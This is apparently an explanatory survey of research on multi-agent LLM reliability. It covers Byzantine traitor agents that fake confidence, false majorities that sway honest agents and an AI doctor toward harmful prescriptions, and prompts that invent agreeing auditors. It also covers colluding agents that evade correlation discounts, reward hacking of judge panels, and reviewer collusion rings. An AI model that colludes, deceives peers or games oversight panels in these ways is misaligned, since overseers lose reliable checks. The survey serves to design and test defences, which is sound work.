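*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called CP-WBFT, in which each agent rates its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 1. Agents first adopt answers from neighbours that are more confident than they are. The protocol then selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

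This removes the advantage of having many identities, but one dishonest identity is now enough to change the result. If six agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and a seventh gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1, the wrong answer wins. Any agent can freely claim certainty, and no other participant checks the claim.

Zheng and colleagues report that the protocol worked with six "Byzantine" agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. However, these six agents were just weaker models. In one version, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers picked ten questions per task that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. None of the agents lied about its confidence, yet when they stated their own confidence and could all communicate, the group was right on only 30% of the safety questions, compared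 with 90% of the mathematics questions.

A second version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for it, and it gave the right group answer every time. This version is harder to fool with words, but it requires access to every model's internals. If each operator runs the estimate on its own agent and reports the result, that report is again only an unverified claim. Both versions therefore replace an assumption about how many agents are honest with the assumption that all of them report their confidence truthfully, which is not guaranteed either.

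In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a group of seven agents that included one traitor, which sent answers to unrelated questions and claimed a confidence of 1. Four of the other agents ran on GPT-5 and two on the weaker GPT-4o. On 30 common-sense questions, with all the agents connected, CP-WBFT reduced the accuracy of the GPT-5 agents from 85% to 17%.

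### Letting the receiver judge

The alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents with which it can exchange messages.
2. Each agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives. To do so, it has its own model solve the problem and compare the results.
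3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of those that remain, and the agents repeat the exchange.

In the same test, the accuracy of the GPT-5 agents only slipped from 83% to 82%.

The protocol assumes that no reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, including honest agents with weak models. It also needs a network with enough links that discarding F messages per agent does not split the group into isolated parts. The network's designer can guarantee enough links, but choosing F does not enforce the limit on unreliable neighbours. An operator who can surround an agent with more than F identities can exceed that limit.

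Lee and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on problems from a mathematics competition, with four honest agents and three traitors. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents had the right answer to 93.3% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus and 10.0% under CP-WBFT. The classical bound requires seven honest agents when there are three traitors, but four could do well here because they could solve the problems themselves and did not have to rely on counting votes.

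The comparison with no discussion at all matters more for an overseer. All four honest agents had solved every problem correctly before exchanging any messages, so a simple majority vote would have scored 100%, with four correct votes out of seven. Self-Anchored Consensus did slightly worse and needed 91 model calls per problem instead of seven. Its advantage over CP-WBFT also comes from an easy test. The researchers tried only traitors that answered a different question, and a capable model should readily reject such answers. They also warn that an overconfident agent may score correct answers below its own wrong one and discard them.

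### How stronger models fare

Both number-game studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their failure rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Tests of stronger models have used other tasks, and most included no traitors.

In Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, five agents planned a software system by each choosing six numbers to describe its design. Groups running on GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 came close to agreement in eight of nine runs, after 9 to 18 rounds. The ninth used up its computing budget just short of the target level of agreement. The prompt told the agents to compromise in every round, and in trials without that instruction, disagreement often grew.

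In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on staffing decisions. Each agent held one private fact about the coming week and could explain its proposals to the others. On the simpler task, groups of four agents reached an accurate decision, with final proposals within one worker of each other, in 91.7% of runs. On a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. The success rate fell to 38.3% and varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only five.

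In many of the failed runs on the harder task, the agents found the answer but did not agree on it. A program that took the median of the agents' proposals would have been accurate in 68.3% of runs, much more often than the agents were both accurate and in agreement. However, Gao had not asked them to agree. The experiments also included no traitors and assumed accurate membership records.

El Mir and colleagues did include traitors, in groups with larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The traitor announced in every round that it would cooperate and then did not. The rate of full cooperation fell to zero in every mix of models. Better models could not have prevented this, because full cooperation required all four agents to cooperate and the traitor was one of them.

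## Debate and advice panels swayed by a false majority

A fake participant in a secret ballot adds one vote. If the participants talk first, the fake one can also change honest votes, because language models tend to move towards an answer because others support it. Minority judges often did this in Carro and colleagues' panels.

In the running example of nine voters, adding two fakes that vote but don't talk lowers the chance of a correct majority from 90% to 73%. If the fakes instead talk but don't vote, and this lowers each honest voter's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the chance also falls to 73%. If they do both, it falls to 48%, assuming the honest voters' errors stay independent.

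Models also agree more readily than people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of agents the starting answers of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about how to test a rule. After adjustment for differences in how people and agents took part, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people, by about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode, but the agents' consensus did not track accuracy.

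### An AI doctor with colluding advisers

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, Teesside University, 2025) tested an AI doctor that receives advice from several assistant agents before it prescribes a treatment. The main test used 50 questions about common conditions such as asthma and hypertension, mostly with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All four assistants were dishonest and recommended the same wrong treatment. The researchers counted a prescription as harmful if its drug, dose or frequency differed from the reference answer.

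They compared three versions of the doctor. A scripted doctor accepts the assistants' answer whenever more than three of them agree. A consensus-following doctor reasons for itself but is instructed to respect the majority, and a neutral doctor has no such instruction. They then added a verifier, a separate agent that checks the prescription against clinical guidelines and can overrule it.

| Doctor | Harmful prescriptions | Accuracy |
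|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 100% | 0% |
| Consensus-following | 98% | 2% |
| Neutral | 98% | 2% |
| Consensus-following, with verifier | 0% | 100% |

In one example, the reference treatment for hypertension was lisinopril, but the assistants all recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The consensus-following doctor acknowledged that the guidelines named lisinopril and prescribed hydroxyzine anyway. With the verifier in place, the final prescription was lisinopril.

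The figures without the verifier are weaker evidence of conformity than they seem. The scripted doctor had to fail every time because its rule accepts anything four assistants agree on. The neutral doctor often chose the right drug but the wrong dose, and Bashir and colleagues report no run without dishonest assistants, so many of those errors may have been its own. Better evidence comes from a small trial on single questions, in which the consensus-following doctor resisted two dishonest assistants but gave in to four or six. This happened with both Llama and xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

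The verifier's perfect score also calls for caution, because the verifier had access to the reference answers that the researchers used for scoring. ChatGPT had generated both the questions and the answers. The experiment shows that assistants cannot outvote a check that ignores how many of them agree, but not how often a verifier would find the right guideline for a real patient with several illnesses.

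### Changed answers that the transcript hides

Psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people go along with a group but keep their own view, from private acceptance, in which their view changes too. Majorities mostly produce compliance in humans. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both in groups of ten AI agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. None, one or three of the agents kept asserting the same false answer, and the others received no warning.

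After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call that the other agents could not see. A judge model also labelled each public message as endorsing the false answer, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it. The tests covered six models and 143 questions.

Before discussion, honest agents gave the false answer 0.2% of the time. By the end, they gave it 0.6% of the time in groups without an attacker, 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. If each group of ten had then voted, the false answer would have received about five votes on average with one attacker and about seven with three. Honest agents would have cast most of these votes, and they also helped to spread the error. With three attackers, an honest agent that had not yet adopted the false answer did so in 9% of rounds if no honest peer held it, and in 66% if at least five did.

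Little of this was visible in the discussion, so a human who read the transcript would have underestimated the damage. With three attackers, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Those that still gave the true answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns.

Huang and colleagues had told the agents to draw on the group's discussion, so the private answers might only have summarised it. The researchers then asked each agent for the answer it believed correct. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases. By this measure, the agents had changed their own answers, not just their statements. But the change depended on the conversation. Each agent answered with the last five rounds in view, and the underlying model stayed the same, so a fresh copy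 that had not read the discussion would answer as the agents did at the start.

Knowing the answer gave the models little protection. Two of them knew 85% of the facts in one set of questions, but when facing three attackers, one abandoned 25% of the facts it had known and the other abandoned 80%. However, most of the models were small or inexpensive, and many questions were about obscure facts that an agent can only recall. An agent has more reason to resist when it can work out the answer.

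### Peers that exist only in the prompt

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked three models to find an identification code, which they could work out by linking three facts scattered through system logs. Every prompt also contained a wrong code. In some conditions, the prompt named two, three or five other AI models as auditors and said they had unanimously agreed on the wrong code. No auditors took part, so the majority existed only in the prompt text.

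GPT-5.4 did worst. The researchers placed the task among texts from three sources. When the prompt described two agreeing auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% among general questions, from 100% to 23% among software bug reports and from 98% to 9% among chat conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to between 59% and 83% at its lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong code, and its accuracy did not change.

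Without auditors, no model adopted the wrong code in more than 2% of cases. A single auditor who endorsed nothing also made almost no difference, except that GPT-5.4's accuracy in the chat conversations fell to 25%. The claim of agreement therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, although in some failures the model disengaged from the task instead of repeating the wrong code. The order of the names also affected accuracy, and swapping two auditors raised it from 37% to 61% in one case.

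Shehata and Li argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right code and then reported the wrong one to fit in, which would be the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. On the bug reports with five auditors, its written reasoning scored 71% for citing the necessary facts, but only 37% of its answers were correct. The reasoning score is unreliable, though, because on the general questions GPT-5.4 cited almost none of the necessary facts even when it had no auditors and got every answer right.

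In a follow-up, *Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (2026), Shehata and Li tried to reduce conformity while a model writes. At each step, their method calculates the probability of every possible next word fragment twice: p under normal instructions, and q under instructions to agree with the peers. It then scores each of the three likeliest fragments as

log p − 20 × max(log q − log p, 0).

Fragments that become likelier under pressure to agree lose points, and the others keep their original score. With the general questions as background, this method reduced how often Google's small Gemma-2 model adopted the false answer from 64% to 31%, and raised its accuracy from 36% to 66%. The accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model barely improved. The method doubles the computation and requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also penalises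 whatever the peers support, so it could make a model reject good advice. The experiments did not test this because they included only false consensus.

### Scoring debaters without knowing the right answer

A panel could instead give less weight to agents with a poor record. An online marketplace can rate each seller on completed sales, but a debate produces one joint answer, which does not reveal who contributed well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, propose a system that scores each debater's own proposal before the vote:

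1. A program measures how well the proposal agrees with the others, treating agents that run on the same model as one source.
2. A small language model estimates whether the proposal is correct.
3. Another small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that others agree.
4. The system combines these scores with the agent's record, selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote. It updates the records afterwards.

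A group of m equally weighted copies of one model gets at most 1 + 0.15(√m − 1) times the weight of a single copy, which is 1.11 times for three copies and 1.32 times for ten.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents with three attackers. On competition mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Its lead was almost the same without attackers (66.8% against 59.3%), so the lead may come more from picking better answers than from resisting attack. On programming tasks, MiniRep led by only 0.2 percentage points under attack, and without attackers it did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Every method in these tests used the agents' first answers without any debate, so the attackers had no chance to influence honest agents.

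MiniRep does not handle a debater who returns under a new name. It assumes that each agent keeps one identity from task to task, and it ties its record of suspicious behaviour to that identity. A debater who took a new name would escape both the record and the three-task restriction that follows a flagged answer. The checks on the current proposal would still apply, but the limit on copies would apply only if the system knew which model the newcomer ran on. Zhang and colleagues expect a registry to supply that information, so whoever controls registration must prevent operators from lying about it or from dropping a name with a bad record.

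### Sealed answers, known speakers, fewer voices and outside checks

The most direct way to stop fakes from changing honest votes is to collect every agent's answer before it reads anyone else's, and to count only those sealed answers. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, this would have limited the three attackers' false answer to about three votes in ten. But the experiment used questions to which models rarely gave the false answer unprompted, so a real panel would start with more errors. Sealing also doesn't remove the fakes' own votes, and colluders can still agree on an answer in advance.

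Counting only first answers discards what the discussion contributes, such as an agent pointing out a bug that the others missed. A panel could seal the first answers, let the agents talk, and pass the decision to a human if many of them switch sides. It would have to check for switches early, because in five of the six models that Huang and colleagues tested, the rate of false answers reached half its final level within one round.

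With speaker authentication, the program that assembles the transcript accepts messages only from registered agents and labels each message with its sender. This would keep out invented peers like those in Shehata and Li's experiment, unless an outside document or a registered agent introduced them in its own text. It would not have helped in the other two experiments, where every dishonest speaker was a real member of the group. Even a correct label does not show who controls the account.

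Capping the number of agents an attacker controls limits its votes more than its influence. In the groups that Huang and colleagues studied, reducing the attackers from three to one lowered the final rate of false answers by only about a quarter. Adding honest agents did not reliably weaken the attack either. With one attacker, 39.3% of honest agents in groups of ten ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% of those that faced the attacker alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Filtering out repeated arguments would not be enough, because colluders can use different arguments for the same false conclusion.

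An outside check on facts works against both fakes and colluders, because its result does not depend on how many participants agree. It needs a reliable source that the participants cannot alter, and the power to overrule them. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, give a formula that shows why the second condition matters. Suppose one agent makes an error, a checker corrects it with probability B, and a third agent makes the final decision. The chance that the error survives is

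σ(1 − B) + τB,

where σ is the chance that the final agent keeps an uncorrected error and τ is the chance that it rejects a valid correction. If the checker catches 95% of errors but the final agent always keeps uncorrected errors and rejects 40% of corrections, 43% of errors survive. Even a perfect checker would leave 40%.

Shehata and Li recommend using a final agent from a different model family because they found that some models favour their own family's answers. They also argue that adding agents from one family can push the error rate towards 100%. This second claim is weaker because it relies on an extra multiplier, which they calculated by dividing the observed error rate by the formula's prediction.

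Many oversight decisions, such as whether a new piece of code is safe, have no reference answer. The checker then has to be another fallible judge, and a false majority may sway it too. MiniRep's small language model is exposed to this risk because its input includes how many agents support each answer. A checker meant to resist a false majority should receive the proposal and the evidence but not the vote count.

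## A panel of nine AI judges worth about two independent votes

Sealed answers stop agents from copying one another, but separate agents can still make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how often this happens when nine models judge without access to one another's answers. The models came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

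The judges answered three sets of 1,000 questions. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, a judge picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

### From shared errors to effective votes

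The correlation between two judges' errors, written φ, is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9%. If the same two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average for pairs of judges on MNLI, both are wrong on about 17%.

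The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a panel size. Score each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0. If every judge's score has variance v and every pair of judges has correlation φ, the average score of k judges has variance

(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average score of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

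For nine judges and φ = 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. With the same average correlation, five judges are worth 1.95 votes and a thousand would still be worth fewer than three, because n_eff approaches 1/φ (about 2.6) as k grows.

The formula comes from survey statistics and assumes that the judges have similar error rates and that all pairs are about equally correlated. Kohli checked the second assumption with another method, which divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations. This eigenvalue measures the strongest pattern of shared error and ranges from 1 for independent judges to k for identical ones. This method gave 2.16, almost the same as the formula's result.

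### How far the panel fell short

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine AI judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes of ten simulated human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the AI panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single AI judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if the AI judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

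Kohli estimated each judge's error rates at three levels of question difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about the question. A simulation then used those rates to predict how a panel of nine independent judges would do. The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and on two of the three sets it did clearly worse than its best member.

Even a rule requiring unanimity would have let errors through. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

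Some of the errors may come from the answer key, because many questions were ambiguous. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers did not help either, leaving the panel worth 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

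Human labels appear about twice as independent, but this comparison is rough. For each question, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred available, rather than using a fixed panel of ten people. The human figures therefore reflect how hard each question was for people in general, not whether particular people tend to think alike. The correct answers also came from human labels.

### Newer models and other tasks

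The result has held up with newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave questions from the same three sources to 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By the same formula, these judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. This implies an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than among the original nine, although the larger panel contained more models from the same companies.

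The figure depends on what the votes are for. Li and colleagues also compared the panel's mix of answers with the mix of human labels, which matters when a question has no single right answer. The 32 judges matched the human mix about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would. On another measure, which reflects only how varied the judges' errors are, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5.

Studies of other tasks have found similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked e-commerce data were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still beat every individual judge, so a low effective number does not make a panel useless. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something such as a web page. Sixteen votes were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones, and judges with different models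 or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this excess is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if from different companies.

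In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that removes agreement expected by chance. Without this correction, accurate models look more alike than they are, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

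A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test to the Qwen model's 41%.

Mixing model families gives inconsistent protection. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's value to 1.93 independent votes. Models from different companies can also give nearly identical wrong answers. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking a Google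 model to one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

### A shared flaw acts like a single operator

Nobody cheated in Kohli's experiment, and all nine judges were distinct models that would have passed any identity check, but the vote count was still misleading. Under the Byzantine bounds, a group of nine can tolerate two faulty participants, or four if a trusted program counts the votes, but all nine judges were faulty at once on 51 of the MNLI questions.

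A flaw that many models share therefore affects the vote count in the same way as an operator who controls them all. The main difference is that an operator can choose which decision to corrupt, while a shared flaw causes errors wherever training happened to introduce them. But someone who knows about the flaw and can influence what the panel reviews can also choose which decision to corrupt, without controlling any accounts on the panel.

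Even without an attacker, a system may exploit the judges' shared errors if it generates many candidate answers and keeps the one that the panel scores highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that averaging the scores doesn't remove the shared error, and that selecting the highest-scoring answer then amplifies it. The selected answer is likely to be one that all the judges overrate.

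### What the effective number misses

The effective number of votes may not show that one model controls every majority decision. Suppose five of the nine judges are copies of one model, and the other four make errors that are independent of the copies' errors and of one another's. The copies form 10 of the panel's 36 pairs and have a correlation of 1, while the other 26 pairs have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.28, so the formula gives about 2.8 effective votes, more than for Kohli's panel. The eigenvalue method gives 9/5, or 1.8.

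Yet the five copies decide every majority vote, and the other four judges never affect the result. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the panel is too, so it is worth exactly one vote. The formula gives a higher figure because it describes the average of all nine votes, which the independent judges still affect.

A panel can also become more accurate with almost no change in this measure. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied seven AI judges that reviewed code and were worth 2.61 independent votes. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the code's tests raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, while the measure only changed to 2.57. The whole gain came from the 16% of cases in which the judges had split four to three, because changing one vote cannot reverse a wider margin.

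The tests could not correct most of the panel's 569 wrong decisions, because 370 of them had wider margins. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses confident mistakes of this kind by checking agreed approvals against evidence when the risk of a shared error seems high. In Shu's experiment, the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, both more often than any version of the panel.

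### Discounting correlated votes

Counting the five copies as one vote would leave the copied-model panel with five independent voters, and a majority of them would be right 84% of the time instead of 70%.

Researchers have developed this idea furthest for quadratic funding, a way of dividing a subsidy among public projects. The method calculates each project's funding by adding up the square roots of its donations and squaring the total, before any adjustment to fit the budget. One donation of $100 produces $100 in funding, but a hundred donations of $1 produce $10,000. Someone with $100 can therefore increase a project's funding a hundredfold by posing as a hundred donors.

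In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue that blocking fake accounts would solve only part of the problem, because real people also act in groups. They see no mathematical difference between natural coordination and a planned scheme. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin's explainer *wtf is cluster matching qf* likewise treats fake donors as an extreme case of dependence and employees of one company as a milder one.

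The simplest discount adds up each group's donations before taking the square root. If the hundred $1 donors all belong to one group, the project gets $100 again. This version did not meet the researchers' definition of collusion resistance, so they designed a refinement that does, provided the system has accurate data on who belongs to which group.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) reports that Gitcoin used a related method in 89% of its funding rounds over about a year and a half, distributing just over $4 million. This is good evidence that a discount is practical. But the paper's simulations and interviews with eight organisers mainly address fairness and public benefit, so it remains unclear how well the method works when donors hide their connections.

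Discounts have so far done little for AI panels. Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority:

- One method estimated each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. It closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI.
- Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained at most 0.2 percentage points.
- Weighting them by their correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on a task of choosing the better of two responses, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

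A correlation discount works best when a panel has an obvious cluster, such as the five copies. If every pair is equally correlated, all the judges get the same weight and the discount changes nothing. Kohli concludes that no weighting could extract a third independent vote from the panel. This would be too strong as a claim about accuracy, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and on SNLI it would have closed almost half the gap. However, it is hard to know which judge is best without already having the correct answers.

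In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with three judges. They reduced a judge's weight if it shared unusual errors with the other judges or with the model under review. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so the discount added only 0.1 percentage points.

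Choosing different judges may help more than reweighting the existing ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. The swaps that added the most diversity raised the researchers' measure of it by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains may shrink on new questions, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same questions.

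### Agents that disagree until it matters

An operator could evade discounts based on past answers by making its agents differ on unimportant items and agree only on the one that matters.

Suppose an operator controls five of nine agents, and all nine behave like independent judges with a 30% error rate on 999 test questions. On the next question, the operator's five agents all give the same wrong answer, which decides the vote. This raises the measured correlation between any two of them by only about 0.002, while chance alone typically shifts a correlation estimated from 1,000 questions by about 0.03. The panel's effective number falls only from 9 to about 8.95.

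A discount could make matters worse by favouring the operator's agents over honest ones. Nine honest judges like Kohli's are worth 2.18 votes on MNLI. If a rule weighted each group by its effective number of votes, three of the operator's agents that seemed independent would count as three votes and outvote all nine honest judges. To seem independent, the agents would have to answer some test questions wrongly, which would lower their accuracy scores. But the honest judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI questions, so occasional errors would not stand out.

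Kuai and colleagues warn that an operator can alter outputs or explanations to hide dependence without changing how a model decides. Their index gives extra weight to shared errors on easy questions, but it covers only the questions in the test. Gitcoin's community met a similar problem when a researcher grouped voters by the options they chose. *Q.E.D. Program Update Two* notes that strategic behaviour would need to be resolved before anyone could use the method this way. If a group consists of voters with identical choices, a voter can leave it by changing one minor choice.

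A low effective number of votes is therefore good evidence that a panel's judges are dependent, but a high one does not establish that potentially hostile agents are separate. Testing agents on items that look like real decisions makes it harder for them to fake independence, because they must recognise the decision that matters. This does not help if the operator has given them a private signal. A scheme could instead group agents by who runs them, who pays for them or, as in MiniRep, which model they use, but it would then depend on the accuracy of those records.

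## Peer review when some reviewers are secretly allied

Separate agents can agree to help one another even when there are accurate records of who runs each agent. Peer review gives them a motive, because participants often review each other's work. A reviewer can raise an ally's score in return for the same favour later, or lower a competitor's score.

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney (2026) simulated conferences to study such alliances. They ran 6,660 simulations with simple numerical agents and 90 with language-model agents, and calibrated the model to public statistics from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. Every agent submits and reviews papers. Four reviewers score each paper, and the top 27% in each research area get in. A colluding reviewer gives an ally's paper the highest possible score.

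### The chance of meeting an ally

Let A be the number of agents in the reviewing pool, m the number of allies the author has there, and R the number of reviewers per paper. Authors can't review their own papers, which leaves A − 1 candidates. Under random assignment, each of the R places goes to an ally with probability m/(A − 1), so the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

E = Rm/(A − 1).

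Li and colleagues call this the exposure index. Collusion needs at least one ally on the paper, and the exact chance of that is

P = 1 − C(A − 1 − m, R) / C(A − 1, R),

where C(n, R) again counts the ways to choose R from n. The fraction is the share of possible review teams that contain no ally. The exposure index puts simple limits on P:

1 − e^(−E) ≤ P ≤ E.

The upper limit holds because a team with two allies counts twice toward E but only once toward P. For the lower limit, suppose the reviewers are chosen one at a time. The first is an outsider with probability 1 − m/(A − 1). Each outsider chosen raises the proportion of allies among the remaining candidates, so the chance of choosing no allies is at most (1 − m/(A − 1))^R, which never exceeds e^(−E).

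In a pool of 10,000, a member of a ring of 20 has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper, the expected number of allies reviewing the member's paper, E, is 0.0076, so the paper has less than a 1% chance of meeting an ally. A top score from an ally changes the decision on only about 31% of the papers that receive one, because the others are too far from the cutoff. In the simulation, collusion got 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted.

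Enlarging the pool of agents protects random assignment from secret alliances, as long as the alliances do not grow too. When agents chose their own allies and had about 100 each, the total value of the accepted papers fell by 18.3% in a pool of 250 agents but by only 2.7% in a pool of 1,000.

### Why bids remove the protection

Large conferences usually don't assign papers at random. They let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and this gives allies a way to find one another's work. Suppose the assignment software grants each ally's bid independently with probability π, and then fills the remaining places at random. One bid fails with probability 1 − π and all m bids fail with probability (1 − π)^m, so the chance of meeting an ally is at least

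1 − (1 − π)^m.

The pool size does not appear in this formula, so no amount of growth can push the chance below this floor. For a ring of 20 with π = 10%, the floor is 86.5%. The simulations with 10,000 reviewers show how much difference bids make:

| Ring size | Papers won by collusion, random assignment | With 10% of allies' bids granted | With 30% granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
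| 20 | 0.243% | 42.7% | 71.0% |

The figure of 71.0% is close to the maximum, because about 27% of papers would be accepted on merit and collusion can add at most the other 73%. Each of the 19 allies has a 30% chance of a successful bid to review a paper. At least four bids succeed 87% of the time, and the ring then supplies every reviewer.

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect in a simulation with language-model reviewers. The simulation used 100 synthetic papers and rings of two or three reviewers who worked in related fields. When ring members bid honestly, 28–30% of the papers the ring wanted to promote had at least one member as a reviewer. When they coordinated their bids, the share rose to 72–77%. Ring members scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did.

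To keep a ring's chance of meeting an ally below x, the conference must keep π below 1 − (1 − x)^(1/m). For x = 10%, that means granting fewer than 2.60% of allies' bids for a ring of five and fewer than 0.55% for a ring of 20. Organisers can't tell which bids come from allies, but they can limit the probability of every pairing. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first gives each pairing of a reviewer and a paper a probability no higher than a cap, then draws the assignment at random from those probabilities.

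A cap low enough to stop a large ring would be hard to meet. The assignment probabilities for a paper with four reviewers must add up to four, so a cap of 0.55% requires more than 700 possible reviewers for each paper, many of whom may know little about its subject.

### When the allies are fake

Identities run by one operator are allied from the start, and peer review has already had such cases. Shah, Bok and colleagues report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) that staff at OpenReview, a platform many AI conferences use, found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Dishonest researchers used such profiles to review their own papers favourably, and some ran several. Every profile had passed an email check, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities.

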